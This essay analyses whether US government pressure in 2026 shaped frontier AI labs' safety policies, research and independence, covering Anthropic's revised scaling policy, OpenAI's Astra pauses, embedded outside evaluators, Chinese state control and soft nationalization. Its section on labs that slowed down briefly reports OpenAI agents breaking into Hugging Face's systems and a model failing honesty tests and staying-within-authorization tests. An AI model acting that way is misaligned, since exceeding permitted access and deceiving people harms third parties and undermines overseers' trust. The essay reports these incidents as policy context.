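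Some critics suspected that Pentagon pressure was a reason for the change. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* called the Pentagon's pressure campaign "the elephant in the room" because Anthropic's announcement did not mention it. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. Zvi Mowshowitz raised an objection unrelated to the Pentagon in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable itself.

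The timing of the new policy is weak evidence that government pressure caused it, even though Anthropic published it on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The company's talks with the Pentagon had already been difficult for months by mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), so a revision published at almost any time that winter would have coincided with them. The company also could not have written the policy in a day. An insider says the push for the change began in February 2025, before Anthropic had its Pentagon contract and well before the "any lawful use" demand.

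The content of the change is also evidence against a link. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the company publicly refused two days later. The pause pledge concerned training and releasing dangerous models, and no official is known to have asked Anthropic to drop it. Dropping it wouldn't have met the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic might still have hoped to look more flexible, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

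Federal policy probably contributed indirectly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons, and that Amodei had spoken of "commercial pressure" from rivals with looser rules. The government left those rivals unregulated, which made it harder to keep a promise to pause. This was influence rather than leverage, because officials didn't threaten to take anything away.

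As one of its reasons, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is not yet possible and will probably require help from the national security community. A lab that wants that protection needs the same agencies it may be fighting over contract terms. Officials could later use this need as leverage and affect the lab's safety practice by refusing to help, though there is no sign that they have done this to Anthropic.

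### Labs that slowed down

The administration has generally wanted labs to move faster, and Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of release. But OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In August it disclosed that it had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in its next model, Astra, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026).

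On 1 September Astra became the first model to receive OpenAI's highest rating for cybersecurity danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards for such a model.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of its updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems again, and by mid-November had only recently resumed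 it, after cutting the models' internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving the earlier update.

No official is known to have requested these pauses or penalised OpenAI for them. OpenAI had its own strong reasons to pause, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and another incident could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. The episodes show that a Pentagon supplier can slow down without asking permission, but they are weaker evidence that it could resist pressure to go faster, since nobody in government seems to have applied any. Some officials may have welcomed the caution, given that the FTC was already investigating the labs.

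A harder test would come if a lab held back a model the Pentagon was waiting for. If officials then moved the work to a competitor, other labs would learn that caution loses them contracts, and the next lab might set its safety thresholds a little lower even if no official asked it to.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Seventeen days later, the companies signed the White House Accord, which contains a weaker commitment to an external auditor. The accord therefore did not prompt the pledges, although both companies may have expected regulation and wanted to shape it.

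Evaluators had asked for this access because they usually saw a model only just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such late tests could not have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations and so has a financial interest in this argument, but the timeline supports it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

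Anthropic has gone furthest. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work under the new arrangement. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

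Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Having that much other business at stake gives Accenture a reason to evaluate Anthropic leniently.

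OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord let OpenAI do less than it had promised and still appear respectable. A weak government standard could therefore lower a lab's safety practice even if no official intended it.

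As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, outsiders at most labs can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The government has some hold over these outsiders too, because the FTC's investigation extends to METR. Anthropic told investors that slowing the pace of development has to happen across the industry, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. It made the same argument when it dropped the pause pledge in February, and this consistency makes competition a more convincing explanation for that decision than pressure from the Pentagon.

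### Research done for the government

Government demand has most clearly shaped the models that labs make for agencies. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said it had built them in response to feedback from national security customers. They refuse less often when handling classified material, and Anthropic trained them to be better at reading intelligence documents and languages important to security agencies. That same month, OpenAI offered to make custom national security models for a limited number of customers.

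The Energy Department's national laboratories are another important partner. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the laboratories' scientists to use. In December the department announced that 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had agreed to work on its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Much of this work involves giving scientists access to existing models, so it may have changed the AI companies' own research very little.

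Anthropic's work on nuclear risk changed one of its products. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, built a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests and began using the classifier on Claude's traffic. The government contributed knowledge that a private company could not easily obtain, because much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret. Because both sides wanted the classifier, their cooperation is poor evidence that the government pressured Anthropic.

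None of the labs publishes how many staff or how much computing power it devotes to government work. Anthropic also hasn't said how much computing power it promised in June for joint research with the government. It has about 5,300 staff, according to thezvi, who took the figure from the prospectus. If Anthropic divided them in proportion to revenue, fewer than 53 would work for government customers. The real number could be much higher, since security research often serves commercial customers too and a new market needs staff before it brings in money.

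Competition seems to determine the largest research priority. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The government would not need to ask for that research and would struggle to stop it by cancelling a contract.

### What happened to Chinese AI companies

The best causal evidence on how government contracts affect AI companies comes from China's facial-recognition industry. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied companies that sold to police and other public security agencies. It used procurement contracts and each company's software registrations, and sorted the software by whether it was for government or commercial customers.

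Some agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a supplier large amounts of video to train on, while others had few. The economists compared how companies' output changed after they won contracts with each kind of agency. Simply comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because better companies win more contracts. Companies that won contracts with camera-rich agencies went on to produce significantly more commercial software than those that won contracts with the others.

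In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao examined why the agencies were buying. They combined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of local unrest and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. Companies that won contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after a contract than in the two years before it, and they innovated for both government and commercial customers.

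In these studies, government demand affected companies' commercial products as well as what they made for the state. But the commercial work grew alongside the government work, so the studies don't show companies giving up projects they would have preferred.

American labs differ from these Chinese face-recognition companies in several ways. Police contracts helped the Chinese companies mainly by giving them data, since police video of faces is also useful for building commercial products. A lab normally has to keep classified material on classified systems, so it cannot freely train its public models on it. Government business is also a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, whereas a police contract could transform a small Chinese supplier. Counting registered programs works for an industry with many similar products, but it could miss a change in priorities at a frontier lab, which might train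 only a few major models a year and release nothing extra when its priorities change.

The Chinese results seem most likely to transfer to cybersecurity. If Anthropic's engineers did help the NSA with hacking operations, they would have learned which tasks the model fails at and what skilled operators need from it. They could use some of that experience to improve commercial models without copying any secret files. Scarce computing power could also make the effect worse than in China, because a large training run for one purpose can delay another.

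### Looking for projects nobody proposed

A researcher who drops an idea because it might annoy the Pentagon leaves no rejected proposal to find, but other evidence could still reveal a pattern.

| Evidence | What would suggest state influence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of computing power by project | Work on topics officials dislike shrinks after a threat | The research stopped producing results |
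| Drafts of research plans | Managers remove topics and mention Washington | Managers use politics as an excuse to cut weak projects |
| Interviews with current and former staff | People at several labs separately describe avoiding the same subject | Those with grievances are more willing to talk |
| Old and new versions of a model | Answers shift towards the government's purchasing rules on model behaviour | Customers asked for the same change |

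METR's staff at Anthropic could see some of these records, but their job is to assess risks, so they would have to decide that political pressure on research is one. Congress or the FTC could obtain more records by subpoena, but officials would then be investigating influence that their own colleagues may have exerted.

Outsiders could also use the events of 2026 as a natural experiment, because Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon work in the same months that OpenAI, Google and xAI gained more. If defense-related jobs rose from 4 to 10 per cent of advertised research positions at those three labs, but only from 4 to 6 per cent at Anthropic, the 4-percentage-point difference in growth would be a rough estimate of how much Pentagon demand had added to the share. The estimate would probably be too low, because Anthropic still works for other agencies and reportedly for the NSA, and it would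 miss any subject that all four labs had learned to avoid.

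## The arguments for independence and for creeping state control

Whether US labs still count as independent depends partly on the definition of control. A government whose contracts shift a few research jobs towards defense influences a lab, but few people would say it controls the lab. A workable test is that the state controls a lab if it can repeatedly override the lab's considered wishes without a new fight each time.

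A lab that wants what officials want is not under their control, however closely they work together. A single government victory may only reflect a weak moment for the lab, such as the weeks before a share sale. If officials have to negotiate for two weeks over every model, the lab can still hope to do better next time. Control has to be judged against the lab's considered wishes, because officials sometimes persuade it. If they show a lab that its model is dangerous and the lab withdraws it, the lab has changed its mind.

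The test leaves out ownership, since a government can hold shares and never use its votes. It also covers both good and bad control. For example, the Food and Drug Administration controls the release of new drugs in the United States, and most people approve of that, even though a company that disagrees with the agency still has to wait.

The test is hard to apply when a lab and the government have no visible disputes, because the lab may be independent and content or may have given up arguing.

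### The Chinese benchmark

China comes much closer to meeting the test. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State funds have taken similar stakes, known as special management shares, in units of other internet companies. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden subjects. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

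A company that wants to launch a chatbot knows what the censors require and trains the model accordingly, so the state doesn't need a new dispute each time. The company is also unlikely to win a court ruling like Judge Lin's.

The Cairo Review nevertheless describes Beijing as steering the labs rather than taking them over, because a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers and commercial energy that made them useful. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, freer movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. The journal also found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas the US military has used Claude in a war. Military work and state control therefore don't always go together, since a state can control what labs release without involving them in its military, and a lab that does a lot of military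 work can still be free to refuse the next contract.

### The case that the labs are still independent

The case for independence has four premises: labs get little of their income from government, one lab refused a government demand and survived, courts intervened, and officials reversed themselves. Few writers defend the whole case, but several support parts of it.

Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has explained why government is not the primary customer for technology companies in general. Critics can answer that a delayed launch costs a lab far more than lost government sales. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in Willison (2026), said that a frontier model earns back a significant part of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts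 four months, OpenAI's 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 used up about 11 per cent of it.

Ball had an interest in the matter because he had just taken a job at OpenAI, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). But he also answered the critics, arguing that investors are paying for huge data centres because they expect to sell AI to the whole world, and would not do so to serve about 100 approved companies. Officials therefore have real leverage over release dates because delays hurt labs, but if they delay models too often, they would damage an investment boom that the administration wants.

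Anthropic's survival is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the Pentagon never carried out its largest threat. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi argued that Hegseth's original announcement would have been "corporate murder" if implemented as written, but that the formal designation was narrow and would not be too disruptive. Defenders of independence can reply that the law constrained Hegseth and that such restraints keep labs independent, which is true as long as the restraints hold.

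The government may also not need to control any particular lab. In his analysis of the industry, jhallard sorted labs by their capability and their willingness to do what the government wants. Officials can pressure a capable lab that refuses, or give chips and electricity to a willing lab that is behind. The Pentagon got around Anthropic's refusal by finding other suppliers. This shows that the government can get military AI, but it doesn't show that the government controls Anthropic, and each lab may still be free to refuse.

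Courts have only partly helped Anthropic. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures appeared designed to punish the company. An appeals court, however, upheld one of the two designations. And thezvi warned that a government has many other ways to hurt a company if it is determined to do so and doesn't care about the damage. Still, the government stopped defending Hegseth's boycott before Judge Lin ruled against it, which suggests that even the prospect of judicial review restrained officials.

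The fourth premise is that officials backed down. Commerce lifted its order on Fable 5 after 18 days. Rozenshtein had predicted within three days that the government would want a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. Critics can point out that Anthropic made concessions in return. These included a stricter safety filter, which the government won after a fight, against a danger Anthropic considered minor.

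*Who loses from the Anthropic fight*, published in political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, offers a more general reason to expect officials to hesitate. The administration wants top-down authority, but it also needs AI companies to carry out its planned changes to the public sector. If it disciplines them harshly, it may lose the reliable partners it was trying to create.

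Jhallard's argument that coercion would ruin a lab supports independence less than it appears to. The risk of ruin gives officials a reason not to want control, but Jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government will get its way, by changing the law if necessary.

### Soft nationalization

The main rival to the independence case is the thesis of soft nationalization, which describes growing state control over labs through many separate policy levers, without state ownership. The thesis dates from 2024, when the best-known prediction came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected the government to gather frontier research into one project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

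The soft nationalization thesis assumes that officials will prefer tools that are easier and less expensive than a full takeover. Buying companies worth trillions of dollars would be legally and financially difficult, and merging them would end the competition that keeps American labs ahead. Officials can instead respond to each new security concern by adding one measure. They might start by requiring reports on test results, move on to approving customers, and later demand a seat on the board. They would take over completely only as a last resort.

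Even extreme state control might not involve seizing a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that on a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the president could direct so much computing power to a government project that private labs could no longer train frontier models. Experts dispute whether this would work in practice, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

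The events of 2026 fit parts of the thesis much better than others.

| Lever | What has happened in the United States | Did it bind a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | CAISI tests, and an early-access period of up to 30 days | No, voluntary on paper |
| Approval of customers | Officials approved lists for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Yes for Mythos 5, no for GPT-5.6, and for less than two weeks each |
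| Limits on foreign users | The June order against Anthropic | Yes, for 18 days |
| Forced supply of a model | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act | No |
| State shares in a lab | OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake | No |
| Directors or managers chosen by the state | None known | No |
| Approval of training runs | None known | No |
| Travel limits for researchers | None known | No |

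The Cairo Review and Kalash both updated the thesis after the June order. The Cairo Review expects three stages. In the first, the government gains visibility through reports and tests. In the second, labs need permission for some training runs and launches. In the third, the military and intelligence agencies depend on the labs so heavily that they demand priority access and secure facilities. It concludes that soft nationalization is already under way and that the struggle is now about who has the authority to release a model. Kalash goes further and counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence and export controls as forms of nationalization, so by his definition nationalization itself has begun.

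Definitions this broad would include things nobody calls nationalization, such as the government's close regulation of banks and airlines and its contracts with thousands of companies. If every measure from a routine contract to a seizure counts as a step toward nationalization, almost nothing could be evidence against the thesis. The label may also turn people against some monitoring of labs that they would otherwise accept.

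The 2024 version also predicted that Washington would avoid holding back American AI unless China agreed to similar limits. That now looks doubtful, because officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June without any such agreement. They did not restrict research, so the prediction has failed only for the release of models.

### Is control creeping?

Those who think the state is gaining control step by step make four claims. The first, that the government has now used each of its levers, is an exaggeration, as the table shows. Officials also apparently took no action against Anthropic's security clearances.

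The claim that precedents outlast the disputes behind them has better support. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued in June that labs now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He lists the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's limited preview and a "voluntary framework" for frontier models that the administration reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish.

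Officials can also learn from a precedent to be careful. After the order against Anthropic, they approached OpenAI with a request. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described a behind-the-scenes scramble in which labs negotiated with agencies that were sometimes at odds. That looks more like improvisation than control, but officials can easily repeat a request that works.

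The unpublished framework could matter more than either episode. If it sets a routine that every lab follows, officials can get what they want without a fight, and the test for control over release may be met. Outsiders can't tell without the text whether that is the case or whether the framework is merely voluntary, with no consequences for labs that decline.

The third claim is that labs adjust before anyone asks them to. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is probably true, but OpenAI could have noticed the threat without yielding to it. He also quotes Sam Altman, who called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and said it replaced the open launch OpenAI had planned. This is good evidence that OpenAI acted against its own wishes, but the company did so after a request, so the example doesn't show that labs adjust before being asked.

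Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that every American company should have been protesting and that those that stayed quiet were afraid of being next. Anthropic's rivals may also have stayed quiet because they stood to gain its customers, so silence is weak evidence of fear. OpenAI did speak against the designation, while accepting the Pentagon's contract terms.

The last claim is that the government's demands have spread from the use of models to their release. The Pentagon's contract demand became public in February and Commerce acted in June, but it is uncertain whether the first led to the second. The two departments had different reasons, and a model with strong hacking abilities might have worried Commerce even if Anthropic had accepted every Pentagon term.

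Soft nationalization could happen without a master plan, though. The Cairo Review expects state control to grow through improvised responses to successive crises, because each dispute exposes a gap in the government's powers and creates pressure to fill it. It interprets a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, as an early sign of contingency planning.

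Cloud companies may extend the government's reach, as Amazon did when it reported the Fable 5 bypass. The government needs fewer inspectors of its own if a lab's cloud provider will report problems to it, and the lab cannot easily switch providers.

Some critics expect the next demands to be about what models say. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that an increasingly authoritarian government will be tempted to shape how models describe the world. Conner can easily imagine officials secretly making such demands a condition of releasing a model. No public evidence shows that they have done so. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that decisions about who may use a model are moving from open politics into national security, where such a demand would be harder to detect.

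Grogan (2026) suggests in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the state could control the technology without controlling the labs. A government that holds a model's weights can use them whatever the supplier's policies, so it could build classified systems on open-weight models instead of arguing with companies over terms. Grogan's claim that such models have reached frontier performance is too strong, given how far Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models in the government's hacking tests. If the gap narrows, the state would need the labs less, which could give them more freedom.

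### Does the state have too little control?

Other writers reject the idea that more state power is the danger. Just Security found it ironic that the US government depends on a company it is openly at odds with, and argued that a government that refuses to regulate the labs "remains at their mercy". On the right, Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI* complained that commentators had hardly tried to explain why private companies should be allowed to build such systems at all.

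The strongest argument for this position is public accountability. A lab's decisions affect people who have no contract with it and own none of its shares. Those people can vote out a president who misuses AI, but not a lab's chief executive, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His good intentions do not solve the problem, because the public would have no remedy against a successor with worse ones. Decisions with such wide effects should therefore belong to officials whom voters can remove.

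Palmer Luckey, founder of weapons maker Anduril, applied this argument to the Pentagon dispute in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He pointed out that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" have no settled meaning. Someone has to decide, for example, whether protecting an asset during an attack is defensive, and if a contract leaves that decision to the supplier, a company executive ends up making military policy. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and benefits when suppliers impose fewer limits, but the problem he describes is real.

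Thompson called Luckey's argument good, then made a harsher one based on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI is that powerful, no government would let a private company develop it and dictate terms to the military. Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position, he thought, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

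This argument predicts how states will behave but does not show that they would be right to behave that way. It also depends on future models, since Thompson accepted that current ones do not rival the US military. According to The Cairo Review, Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the nuclear comparison because the same chips are used for video games and medical imaging. Huang has a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips. *Open platforms beat power plays* blames the labs, arguing that a company that markets its product as a bomb makes export controls more likely.

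Ball answered the accountability argument in *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional in March, before he joined OpenAI. He wrote that military contracts often limit what the buyer can do. For example, a supplier may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, or bar the use of a communications system in certain countries. Ball conceded that Anthropic's limits felt more like policy than engineering and that the military probably should not accept such terms, but two administrations had accepted them.

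Ball thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and written a rule to stop its contractors from accepting similar limits in classified work. Instead it punished Anthropic, which he thought went much further. He imagined the military asking Google for everyone's search records and threatening to designate the company if it refused to sell them. He saw no difference in principle between this and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and he warned readers not to assume that government control is democratic control.

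Voters can hold officials to account only for decisions they can see. A private letter to one company, or a framework that outsiders cannot read, gives the public little more say than a decision by Amodei would. The accountability argument therefore supports a published law much more strongly than it supports what the executive branch did in June. Thompson also wanted new laws and stronger oversight. Ball explained that neither side waited for them because passing a law has become so difficult that people who want a policy soon look for another tool, such as a contract.

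### Regulation or factional power

Many critics of the June order want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies but asks for a transparent process. Transformer agreed that companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but called the order the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the launch.

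These critics fear that the party in power will use its leverage over labs for its own ends. Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, refusing the Democratic National Committee, and keeping both decisions secret. It could also hold up one lab's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank that opposes Trump, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

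His remedy is for Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Amodei also supports a power to block unsafe models, and Rozenshtein noted that Amodei wanted it to come with protection against political favouritism.

Such a law would give the state more lasting control over releases than it has now, since every lab would have to comply for each release. Amodei and Conner would welcome that. They objected to the June order's lack of rules, so evidence that the state is gaining control does not by itself count against the state.

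Defenders of the administration can reply that an emergency leaves no time for hearings. Conner's proposal partly addresses this, because a temporary order could take effect before a court reviewed it. Defenders can also reply that every elected president belongs to a party. But voters choose a president to carry out the law, and that does not entitle him to apply it only to companies he dislikes. Officials would have to treat similar models alike, and the evidence on whether they did so in June is mixed.

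### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes would end if the right documents came out. Others would continue even if everyone knew everything.

| Dispute | Fact or definition? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would OpenAI have limited GPT-5.6 if Commerce had left Anthropic alone? | Fact | Company messages from before and after 12 June |
| Can a lab ignore the August framework without being punished? | Fact | The text, or a lab that tries it |
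| Did other labs stay quiet out of fear? | Fact | Accounts from people at several labs |
| Does a lab lose its independence if it agrees under threat? | Definition | An agreed test for control |
| Is the state in control if it gets what one lab refused from another? | Definition | A decision on whether control means control of a lab or of the technology |
| Is licensing under a law a form of nationalization? | Definition | An agreed meaning of the word |

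Kalash and a defender of independence could agree on every event of 2026 and still reach opposite conclusions. Kalash would count the export controls as a form of nationalization, while the defender would point out that Anthropic negotiated their removal and kept its owners. The repeated-success test favors the defender for now. The government got much of what it wanted from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but it had to negotiate with each, and it never got Anthropic to drop its two limits on military use.

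The factual dispute over the August framework matters more, because it could change that answer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November without any known quarrel with officials. That would be expected whether the company was free to launch when it liked or had learned to wait for approval.
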